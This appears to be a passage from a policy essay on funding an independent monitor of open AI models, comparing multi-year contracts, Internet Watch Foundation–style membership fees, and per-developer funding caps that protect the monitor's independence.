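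Long contracts are cheaper to start and easier to end. Suppose five funders each pay a fifth of the cost on five-year terms, with one contract up for renewal every year. If a funder left, the monitor would lose about $2.2 million a year, which would hurt it but not force it to close. The contracts should require at least a year's notice, far more than Shadowserver got, and pay for a reserve that the monitor can spend only on legal costs. The European Commission's three-year tender shows that a public body can sign such contracts too.

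Membership fees can last longer than either if the members need what they pay for. British internet companies set up the Internet Watch Foundation in 1996, after the police warned that they might prosecute companies over illegal images on their services. More than 200 companies now pay it membership fees based on their size and sector. In return, they can use its lists of web addresses to block and its hashes of known images. Its analysts confirmed abuse material on more than 291,000 web pages in 2024.

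If a monitor of open models had 200 members, full monitoring would cost each of them an average of $56,000 a year. Metadata and tracing would cost each member $4,000 a year, which is less than DoorDash spent running any one of the 25 Chinese model families it declared to Congress. Members could check each model they used against a daily list of parent models, hashes and known faults.

Companies joined the British foundation because they feared prosecution, and no law yet gives them a similar reason to fear hosting a language model stripped of its safeguards. A fee-funded service would probably have to start with undressing apps and the adapters that imitate real people, because the EU's new ban gives hosting companies reason to worry about those. It could add language models later if enough business customers wanted to know what was inside the products they bought.

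The foundation's members also have little reason to dispute its findings, since no respectable company defends images of child abuse, whereas developers would dispute a poor score for their own model. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes one safeguard. The non-profit, which technology companies helped to found, accepts its main corporate funding as general support that donors can't earmark. A company can still threaten to stop giving, so a monitor should also cap the share of its budget that any developer pays. With a cap of 2 per cent, OpenAI could withdraw only about $224,000.

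Fees also bring back the free-rider problem. To get around it, the monitor could sell the daily list and the tracing service but release serious warnings to everyone at the same time.
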